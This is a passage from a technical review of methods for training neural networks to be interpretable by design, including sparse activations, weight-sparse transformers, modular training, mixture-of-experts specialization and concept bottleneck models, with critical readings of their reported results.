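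To measure readability, three of the researchers judged 60 units from each model without knowing which model they came from. For each unit, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages of text on which it was strongly active. They marked the unit interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60%. One unit responded to text in base64, an encoding common in web addresses, and another to numbers only when they counted people. At 64 layers the share was 42%, compared with 33% for the ordinary model, a difference of about five units that could easily be due to chance.

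The LayerNorm that rescued the performance also weakened the result. If every entry in a list becomes ten times smaller, dividing by the standard deviation restores the original size. The denominator of the softmax therefore cancels out:

LayerNorm(SoLU(*x*)) = LayerNorm(*x* · exp(*x*)).

The competition between units changes the activations a researcher sees, but not what the rest of the network receives. Only the exponential affects the rest of the network, by exaggerating the differences between units. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features survived as patterns of small activations, which the LayerNorm then amplified. They concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to read while hiding others more deeply, and later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about it. Their test showed only the strongest activations, so it could not detect the hidden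 features. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore poor evidence that units are monosemantic, although it is good evidence about what they do when strongly active.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a constraint at one point in a network may leave its incentive for superposition intact. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does.

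### A penalty on long connections

In ordinary training, a unit's position in its layer makes no difference, because swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. In a brain, however, a long connection uses space and energy. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) imitates this with a method called brain-inspired modular training.

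They gave every unit a position in an imagined plane, with each layer as a row, and minimized

prediction loss + *λ* Σ *d* |*w*|,

where *w* is the weight of a connection, *d* is its length, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. (The full version also penalizes the constants added at each unit.) If *d* were the same for every connection, this would be an ordinary penalty that favours small and zero weights. In one set of experiments the rows were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart, and the length was the horizontal distance plus the vertical. A connection straight up then had length 0.1, while one from corner to corner had length 2.1 and paid 21 times the penalty for the same weight.

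Gradual weight updates tend to get stuck because a badly placed unit would have to build up connections in a new place while losing its old ones, so the method also swaps the positions of units directly. At regular intervals, such as every 200 training steps, it picks the units with the largest total weights, tries swapping each with every other unit in its layer, and keeps the swap that shortens the connections most. Units keep their weights when they move, so the network's predictions stay the same.

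On small problems, a simple drawing of the resulting network shows its structure. Liu and colleagues trained one network to compute two formulas, one involving only the first and third inputs and the other only the second and fourth, and it split into two separate halves. Another, trained to compute √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²), ended up with a layer in which only one unit was active, and that unit closely tracked the sum under the root. A network trained to combine rearrangements of four objects represented each rearrangement with nine active numbers, one of which indicated whether it was odd or even.

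Modules that look separate in a drawing of a network do not always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three distinct modules, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The network appeared to combine the modules' outputs by voting, so no module could be understood on its own.

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as absent or modest. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three tasks. On recognizing handwritten digits, it fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more mistakes. On the three formula tasks, the error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though from very low levels. They applied the method to a transformer, but only a two-layer one that learned to fit a straight line.

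### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made every weight matrix of a language model sparse. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers.

Training begins with a dense network. At each step, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) updates every weight. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still gets updated at the next step, so it can return if that update is large enough. The share of weights kept shrinks gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives it more units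 with fewer connections each.

Activations are also sparse, but only mildly. Whenever one part of the network passes numbers to another, it keeps only the largest quarter. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between loss and readability. They also allowed one dense component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

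#### Finding the circuit for a task

If a network represents each concept in its own place, any simple task should require only a small part of the network. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

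They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single units, single channels of an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search works as follows:

1. Every node receives a number *τ* between −1 and 1. If *τ* is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays frozen at its average over the training data, for every prompt and every token.
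2. A separate round of training adjusts the *τ* values to minimize the loss on the task plus a charge for each node that remains. Switching a node on or off is a sudden step with no slope for training to follow, so the procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.
3. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15 nats. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

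The researchers did the same with dense models that had a similar loss on ordinary code. Circuits in the weight-sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense models, averaged over the tasks, and the ratio was roughly the same at every target loss tested. The small circuits were also necessary, since freezing only their nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

The factor of 16 is a ratio of edge counts, a measure that favours sparse models almost by definition. If a circuit keeps ten nodes in each of two adjacent layers, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. The count is still useful because anyone who wants to understand the circuit has to account for every edge. But it does not show that concepts are 16 times more local. Small circuits can also misrepresent how the whole model does a task, which is a problem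 for any claim that the locality is real.

#### Closing a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks does its task almost perfectly with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, in which each earlier token has a *key* and a *value*, and the current token has a *query*. The attention head copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query.

The circuit has two steps. In the first feed-forward layer, one unit has a positive activation on both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects the start of a string. A second unit is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records the type. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value. When the model reaches the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark, copies its type, and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

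Each of the two units has a role that people can name, with one handling *where* and the other *which*. The two units and the two attention channels they feed have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. They also checked the circuit's nodes on ordinary code, where some were still monosemantic but others were not.

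#### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. Two are right if the list is nested inside another list. The model does this in three stages:

- **Detecting.** The token for an opening bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream, and a channel in an attention head adds these up, giving a signal at every opening bracket.
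- **Averaging.** The head pays equal attention to all earlier tokens, so its output is the average of the signal over the whole context. The model treats this average as the depth of nesting.
- **Thresholding.** A second attention head responds only if the average is high enough, and then raises the probability of a double bracket.

Counting brackets by averaging over tokens should cause specific mistakes, because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. A long enough nested list should therefore look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model, not just the circuit, and it did fail to close long nested lists with a double bracket. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average,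 and such a comment did make the model close the list with two brackets.

Correctly predicting these errors is stronger evidence for the account of the mechanism than the circuit's size or how easy it is to describe, because a wrong account would probably not have predicted them. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. They may well use a similar average, in which case studying the sparse model revealed something about networks that are much harder to interpret.

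The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward units, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and scaled up others to compensate. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

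#### What stays tangled

Gao and colleagues worked through only three of the 20 circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the circuits for more complex tasks, they report that concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other things, although much less than in dense models. They suggest this may be because a small amount of superposition is useful even when connections are scarce, or because their networks were too narrow, with thousands of units per layer where sparse autoencoders often use millions.

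Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active. In the bracket circuit, for example, the average takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A full explanation of such a node must cover how strongly it is active as well as when.

Other researchers have begun to test whether single weights in these models are also interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a unit whose activation is highest on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered", and most negative on "is" and "are".

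The method is far from practical for large models. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to train leading models this way. They hope to learn about dense models from small sparse ones, partly by linking the two during training.

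A less drastic approach limits the connections between tokens. An ordinary attention head usually spreads some of its attention over every earlier token. According to Barez and colleagues, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model with a penalty on this spread until each head attended to only a few tokens, and its performance stayed close to the original's. Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information comes from, but does not give any concept its own unit.

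### Pretraining with few active units

Limiting activations reduces predictive performance much less than limiting weights. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models from scratch with a hard limit that keeps only the *k* largest activations and sets all others to exactly zero. Where the limit applies, later steps cannot amplify the small activations, as they can in SoLU, because those activations are now zero.

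#### Readable entries at a high price

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied such a limit to the hidden state that each layer passes on (the residual stream). They kept 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries in all but the last two layers, and phased the limit in over the first 20% of training. Individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning in an ordinary transformer, but the limit gives them one because it acts on each entry separately.

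The entries became more selective. In the ordinary model's earliest layers, a typical entry responded to a wide range of tokens, with an entropy of about 9.4 (lower values mean activation is concentrated on fewer tokens). In the sparse models, entropy was between 6 and 7 in every layer where the limit applied. Takahashi and colleagues also found an entry associated with the word "work", and adding a constant to it made the model write about engines and power plants. But doing the same with an entry for numbers produced a meaningless stream of number words.

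Their own results show that the limit materially harms performance, although they state that it does not. In the largest model, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 9.33 to 11.63, which corresponds to a 0.22-nat increase in loss. An ordinary model of the same width with 8 layers instead of 24 did better, at 11.22. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing among four answers would give about 25%. Scores on some other tests changed little or even rose, but mostly on tests where the ordinary model was already close to guessing.

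#### Equal loss with more width

A likely reason for this loss is that 2,048 entries are too few when only 64 can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied the limit to the feed-forward layers instead, where adding units is easier. They trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, varying the number of units per layer and the number that could be active. Their main model had 8,192 units in each of its five layers, with only eight active for each token. It reached the same loss as a dense model with 1,024 units per layer.

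To score readability, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each unit based on the passages that activated it most. Using only that description, the model then guessed whether the unit was active in each of 20 new passages, half of which activated it. The scores below are averages over 100 random units.

| Model | Units per layer | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
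| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active units | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone helps a little, but most of the gain comes from the limit on activations. The researchers themselves also examined 20 randomly chosen units and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. Small groups of units could reproduce single predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units gave "eat" 95% of the probability it had in the full model. On 15 other prompts, the median was 12 units.

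This is the clearest evidence that a sparse model can match a dense one in loss and have much more readable units. The score has a similar weakness to the SoLU test, because the test's active passages favoured strong activations over weak ones. The limit also leaves the attention layers and the residual stream dense.

Across the 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to *M*⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ *K*⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵, where *M* is the width of the feed-forward layer relative to the residual stream and *K* is the number of active units. By this formula, cutting the active units from 64 to eight at a fixed width raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The models are tiny, and Korznikov and colleagues note that their units mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states, and storytelling conventions. Concepts from abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world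 might be harder to separate.

They also did the reverse, training a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse unit's role was spread mostly across about 20 dense units, and each dense unit took on parts of the roles of about 150 sparse units. One dense unit combined the roles of sparse units for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. The toy models of superposition had shown such mixing with invented features, and this experiment showed it with features that a network had learned from text.

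#### Lower loss for the same compute

The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues must compute all 8,192 sums before picking the largest eight. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) avoids most of this work by using a separate gating network to choose the units. The gating network computes two short lists of scores, and each unit corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, so two lists of 1,000 scores are enough to choose among a million units. Several of these selections run in parallel, each choosing eight units. The chosen units are linear, because the selection supplies the nonlinearity. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a standard nonlinear function to the units raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

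In the largest models, which had up to 4 billion parameters, fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters were active for each token. Replacing the ordinary feed-forward layers with these sparse ones improved perplexity at all four training budgets when the amount of arithmetic was held fixed, so extreme activation sparsity need not raise the loss under that comparison. Schug notes that the saving may not carry over to training time, because current hardware favours dense computation.

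There is much less evidence on readability, and it comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug compared the *combinations* of units that were active for different tokens. The combinations for names resembled each other, as did those for pronouns and those for punctuation, and the combination for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Swapping the combinations between a prompt such as "The turtle was" and one about another animal shifted the predicted adjective only moderately. But a distributed code would also give similar patterns to similar words, as in Hinton's example of the apes. Schug did not score single units, so these results do not show that the units are any more local than those of an ordinary network.

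## Training networks to split into modules

Some uses of locality do not need readable units. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of a subject, or retrain the part that deals with German, needs to know which group of units is responsible and that the rest of the network does not rely on that group for anything else. Concepts can still share units within the group, and a module of 500 units can hold many more than 500 features in superposition. By the capacity argument, modules should therefore reduce performance less than single-concept units do. People would also have fewer parts to understand, perhaps a few dozen modules per layer instead of thousands of units.

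The explanations are coarser in return. An active chemistry module shows that the model is using chemistry, but not which compound it is representing. Modules also need coordinating. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn that choosing modules separately for each input can complicate training and limit what the whole network can express.

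### Penalizing connections between modules

The most direct approach is to penalize the weights that connect one module to another. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) introduced such a penalty in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, where they called it "enmeshment loss". Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) developed it into "clusterability loss" in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They assign the units of two neighbouring layers to *k* modules and measure how much of the squared weight between the layers stays inside a module:

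*C* = (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over pairs *i*, *j* in the same module) / (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over all pairs).

Here is a layer with four inputs and four outputs, split into modules A and B:

| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 (A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 (B) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 4 (B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The squared weights add up to 18 inside A, 18 inside B and 4 between them, so *C* = 36/40 = 0.9. Replacing the four connecting weights of 1 with a single weight of 4 would raise the total between modules to 16 and lower *C* to 0.69. Because the weights are squared, one strong connection lowers *C* more than several weak ones with the same sum. If all sixteen weights were equal, *C* would be 0.5, or 1/*k* in general.

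Training then minimizes

prediction loss − *λC*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the new term. Golechha and colleagues simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units. Choosing the blocks with a clustering algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

Ordinary networks score poorly on this measure. For Pythia-70m, a small open language model, the clustering algorithm's four-way split had a *C* of 0.24, no better than the 0.25 expected by chance. Two passes of fine-tuning with the extra term raised *C* to 0.97. An ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR10 reached about 0.6 for a two-way split, where chance is 0.5. Ordinary networks may still have functional groups despite a low *C*. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the units of such networks and found that some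 groups matter more, or respond more coherently, than random groups.

The extra term seems to do little harm to predictions in small networks. Golechha and colleagues tried it on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, on a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, and on fine-tuned language models. The small transformer solved its task completely with its modules fully separated. They report no overall decrease in performance on the tasks they studied, but a version of the language model Gemma did worse on chemistry questions after modular training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) directly compares training with and without the term. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 58.8% without the term and 57.7% with it. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, it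 was 47.8% without and 49.0% with, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Modular training also made circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues pruned their CIFAR10 networks down to the connections needed to recognize each class. The circuits from the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those from the modular one. The penalty applied to at most about 1% of the network's parameters, so removing the penalized connections cannot explain the difference, and the rest of the network must have reorganized too.

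But the modules did not develop distinct functions. An early version of the work reported that single modules could recognize certain classes, such as ships or deer, but a later version concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". In Gemma, no module specialized in a branch of chemistry. In GPT-2, modular training made single modules less able to work alone, and for 80% of test cases no module could predict correctly by itself.

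This is less surprising given that *C* depends only on where the weights are. Disconnected modules could score a perfect 1 even if they all worked on every task and the network combined their outputs by voting, as the brain-inspired adding network seemed to do.

Separating modules completely also reduces capacity. Golechha and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. If we cut a layer with room for a million such directions into four equal modules, and require every feature to stay inside one module, each module has room for only the fourth root of a million. That is about 32 directions per module, or about 130 in all. They present this as an advantage because it leaves fewer features to search for. It is also a reason to expect worse performance from networks that need many features, though the small networks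 in these experiments probably don't need many.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

If weights alone do not determine what a module does, one could define a module as a group of units that function alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found in *Clustering units in neural networks* that this definition is ambiguous, because two units can be alike in responding to the same inputs or in having the same effect on the output.

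They trained over 300 networks to recognize handwritten digits, mostly with 64 units in each hidden layer, and measured the similarity of every pair of units within a layer. Input-based measures compared how two units' activations varied across images, or how sensitive the units were to changes in each pixel. Output-based measures compared the units' effects on the network's final layer, or how their effects on the loss depended on each other. An algorithm then grouped the units to maximize a modularity score, which is the share of total similarity within groups minus the share expected by chance.

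Dropout raised this modularity score more than penalties on the weights did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower the score. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them, and they thought this would spread functions over many units. Instead, units within a group became near-copies of one another, apparently so that another unit could supply the information if one was switched off. The effect was much weaker in wider networks. A network can therefore score well on this measure by duplicating units, without dividing its task into separate jobs.

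The input-based and output-based measures also grouped units differently, even in the same layer of the same network. Training brought the two groupings only slightly closer. Digit recognition may have no natural modules, and Lange and colleagues thought the groupings might agree more in larger networks trained on more structured tasks.

The disagreement matters because someone who wants to remove a module cares about its effects. Imagine a chatbot with three units. The first is active on all French text and makes French words more likely. The second is active when someone asks in French how to make a poison, and makes a refusal more likely. The third does the same for questions in English. The second unit belongs with the first if units are grouped by input, since both are active on French text, but with the third if they are grouped by output, since both make refusals more likely. Deleting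 the "French module" found by grouping units by input would also stop the chatbot from refusing dangerous questions in French. Anyone who claims that a network is modular therefore needs to specify whether its modules have separate weights, inputs or effects.

### Giving each class a module

A simple way to split a network is to use class labels and give each class its own module. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) do this for image classifiers in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* by adding three terms to the loss. The first makes images of the same class activate similar sets of units, the second makes images of different classes activate different sets, and the third keeps the number of active units small. After training, each class's module consists of the units that are frequently active for that class, together with their weights.

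The method compares two patterns of activation by the cosine of the angle between them. For example, the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.5. ReLU activations are never negative, so the cosine can reach zero only if the patterns share no active units. A network therefore cannot satisfy this term by rotating its representation.

Ngo and colleagues report modules as small as 2.1% of the original model, with as little as 1.4% overlap in weights and no loss of accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Leavitt and Morcos, who found that rewarding class selectivity always reduced accuracy. A plausible explanation is that Leavitt and Morcos rewarded each unit separately, while Ngo and colleagues shape the pattern across a whole layer and let classes share many units in the early layers. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

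### Modules that compete for inputs

Modules can also specialize without anyone assigning them roles. Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer of 512 units into, for example, four modules. For each image, they compute each module's *energy*, the length of its activation vector, and set the outputs of all but the highest-energy module to zero. A softmax turns the energies into shares, so energies of 5, 2, 1 and 1 give the first module about 92%.

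They then add two terms to the loss:

- **Sharpness** rewards a confident choice for each image, with nearly all of the share going to one module.
- **Balance** rewards even use of the modules across a batch of images.

With the sharpness term alone, one module could be chosen for every image. A module that responds slightly more strongly is chosen for more images, learns more from them and is then chosen even more often. The balance term prevents any module from being chosen for every image, so each comes to respond most strongly to particular kinds of image. Neither term uses the labels, which affect the choice of module only indirectly, because the network still has to classify the images correctly.

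To measure specialization, Rossigneux and Haroun used the *mutual information* between an image's class and the chosen module. It is 0 if the class reveals nothing about the module, and at most 1.39 nats with four modules. These are the results for the 100-class ImageNet subset:

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.05 |
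| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. In larger image networks, training with competition changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.8 points compared with ordinary training.

Rossigneux and Haroun also tried dense training, which uses the same two terms but keeps all the modules active. Modules again specialized in particular classes, but they relied on one another, and accuracy fell when only the winning module was active at test time. In sparse training, only the winner contributes to the prediction and learns from the error, so each module has to work without the others. But the network then depends on the other modules being off. A network with competition in two layers was 59.4% accurate with one module active in each layer and 36.2% accurate with all of them active.

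High mutual information means that modules receive different inputs. To test whether the modules also had different effects, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to its most frequent module, removed each module in turn, and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on other classes. In the second of three hidden layers, accuracy fell by 11.0 points more on the module's own classes, but the difference was 10.6 points in an ordinary network cut into four arbitrary blocks. In that layer, competition had made the choice of module much more informative about the class without making the modules' effects noticeably more separate. The third hidden layer gave better evidence of separate effects, with differences of 18.2 points after competition and 6.8 after ordinary training.

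Accuracy also depended on which layers were split and into how many modules. In single runs, competition between modules in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, while competition in the second and third layers together raised it from 58.1% to 59.4%. Competition probably hurt in the first layer because early features are useful to too many classes for a hard choice between modules. With 16 modules in the second layer, accuracy was 56.8%, about two points below the ordinary network's. These experiments covered at most three layers of image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about splitting a whole language model.

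Like the brain-inspired method described earlier, the version of the method behind these results gives units positions, but it uses them to determine which units compete together rather than to shorten connections. It places the units on an imagined ring and gives each module a centre. A unit belongs mostly to the modules whose centres are near it, so neighbouring units tend to work on the same images. The modules' total width is fixed, so one can gain units only if others lose them. With four modules, using the ring instead of fixed blocks raised mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 and left accuracy about the same.

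### Experts and their topics

Many large language models already have modules. Their mixture-of-experts layers, described earlier, contain blocks of units called experts. A small network called a *router* scores the experts for each token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring few, weighted by those scores.

This procedure doesn't require each expert to have a single topic. If a layer has eight experts and must handle English, French, Python and chemistry, each expert will have to cover many unrelated things. Developers usually also train the router to spread tokens evenly, which can split a common topic between experts and combine several rare ones in the same expert. Using more experts should help. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that experts in image classifiers became more specific to one class as their number grew.

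#### Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) took this idea much further in *MONET*, a language model with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing so many separate experts would take far too much memory, so they build each one from two parts. In the simpler version, a layer stores 512 first halves *U*ᵢ and 512 second halves *V*ⱼ, and expert (*i*, *j*) computes

*E*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *V*ⱼ σ(*U*ᵢ*x*),

where σ is the nonlinear function (the formula omits added constants). Any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from 1,024 stored parts. Another version puts two half-width networks side by side, and performed better. As in the competition method, the training loss rewards even use of the parts and confident choices between them.

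Many of the resulting experts have recognizable topics. One responds to chemical compounds and another to US states. Two experts respond to the letters "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian".

Park and colleagues trained dense models with the Llama design on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks for the better version of Monet, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

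| Parameters (dense / Monet) | No examples (dense / Monet) | Five examples (dense / Monet) |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% / 45.3% | 49.2% / 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% / 47.8% | 51.8% / 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% / 51.1% | 56.7% / 55.0% |

Monet scored lower in every comparison, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, despite having somewhat more parameters. The loss is small, but these averages may understate it because they include tests on which both models scored close to chance. Unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, Monet also does not reduce computation, because it computes all the stored parts for every token and then applies the choice of experts to the results.

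The best evidence for Monet's modularity comes from removing experts. In a version trained on code, Park and colleagues deleted the experts whose routing scores favoured one programming language. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts fell by 9 to 31 percentage points for that language, and by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points for the other five. The experts whose routing favoured one language therefore also mostly affected performance in that language.

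Deleting an expert does not erase its weights, though, because other experts still use them. Expert (32, 49), for example, shares its first half with 511 other experts and its second half with another 511. The experts are local in the routing, but their stored parts form a combination code, like the two-unit code for cats and cars.

Yang and colleagues (2025) combined experts with sparse activations in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Their router favours the experts with the fewest active units. They report performance comparable to dense models on chess and language, and lower perplexity than GPT-2, an old model that is easy to beat.

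#### Experts in ordinary mixture models

Park and colleagues count an expert as specialized in a subject if its routing probability is at least twice as high there as in any other subject. They found no such expert for any of 14 academic subjects in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with far fewer experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied OLMoE and other models and found plenty of specialization, but in narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another completes the names of chemicals. A test based on subjects would miss the bracket-closing expert because it is as useful in physics as in economics.

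Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert, then tested whether another model could use it to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. Most experts scored above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also compared the tokens each expert received with the tokens it made more likely. Here too, inputs and effects gave different pictures of the same module: in late layers, experts became much more distinctive in the tokens they made more likely, especially when the comparison used thousands of narrow categories instead of ten broad ones.

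Single units inside experts seemed more local too. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, the best single unit in a mixture model usually predicted a concept better than the best one in a dense model, and its advantage grew when fewer of the experts ran for each token. OLMoE did better than a related dense model with seven times as many active parameters. Herbst and colleagues say this matches a 2025 finding by Chaudhari and colleagues that toy models with sparser routing had less superposition.

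The test favours mixtures of experts, however. For each expert, it counts only the tokens the router sent there. A unit could score perfectly by detecting the few closing brackets its expert receives, yet be a poor monitor for the concept because other experts handle the rest. The samples also shrink as routing becomes sparser. If one expert in sixteen runs for each token, an average expert receives about 310 of the 5,000 test tokens for a concept, and only about 80 of those remain for scoring. Picking the best result from many experts with such small samples tends to inflate that result, which could produce part of the trend.

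*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) lists the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promotes most. In a count by hand, all ten words clearly belonged to one category for only about 15% of the experts. Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% were catch-alls for common tokens and word fragments.

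## Assigning units to named concepts in advance

In the methods so far, training determines what each unit or module represents, and people have to work it out afterwards. Sometimes a unit or module has no clear meaning, as with the many experts whose most frequent words belong to no single category. The alternative is to write a list of concepts before training, assign one unit to each, and force the prediction to pass through those units. Someone who thinks the value for one concept is wrong can then correct that unit and see how the prediction changes.

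This method requires someone to list the concepts and label the training data with them. The network may also need information that the list leaves out, which is the main reason to expect a loss of accuracy.

### Concept bottleneck models

Around 2009, researchers built systems that recognized faces and animals by first predicting named attributes, but networks trained directly on the final answer soon overtook them. This left the impression that people had to choose between accuracy and named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with modern image networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

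"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes a radiologist working with a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. If the network reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, the radiologist should be able to correct that one judgement and get a new grade. The paper makes this possible by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have exactly one unit per concept. The part of the network below this layer, *g*, predicts the concepts from the image, and the part above it, *f*, predicts the answer from the concepts alone, so the full prediction for an image *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

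Training uses two losses. The concept loss compares each unit in the bottleneck with a human label for its concept, and the prediction loss compares the final answer with the correct one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- *Independent* training fits *f* to the true concept labels and *g* to the images, separately. When the network is in use, *f* receives the predictions of *g*, including mistakes of a kind it never met in training.
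- *Sequential* training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to its predictions, so *f* can learn which concepts *g* predicts unreliably.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once, minimizing prediction loss + *λ* × concept loss. A smaller *λ* gives the network more freedom to bend the concepts in whatever way helps the final answer. At zero, it becomes an ordinary network.

The bird task was to choose among 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. The knee task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten clinical signs.

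| Training | Wrong species | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |

Koh and colleagues call these accuracies comparable to those of ordinary networks. That is fair on the knee task, where the bottleneck did no harm and probably helped slightly. But on the bird task, independent training led to 37% more mistakes than ordinary training, and joint training led to 14% more.

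The difference between the tasks makes sense. Radiologists use those ten signs to assign the grade, so the list contains nearly everything that determines the answer. The bottleneck therefore helps the network learn the right intermediate steps, and a sequentially trained network needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the ordinary one. For the birds, the networks got about 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or roughly four of the 112 in each photograph. Four wrong attributes can easily make one species look like another, and *f* cannot correct them because it does not receive the photograph.

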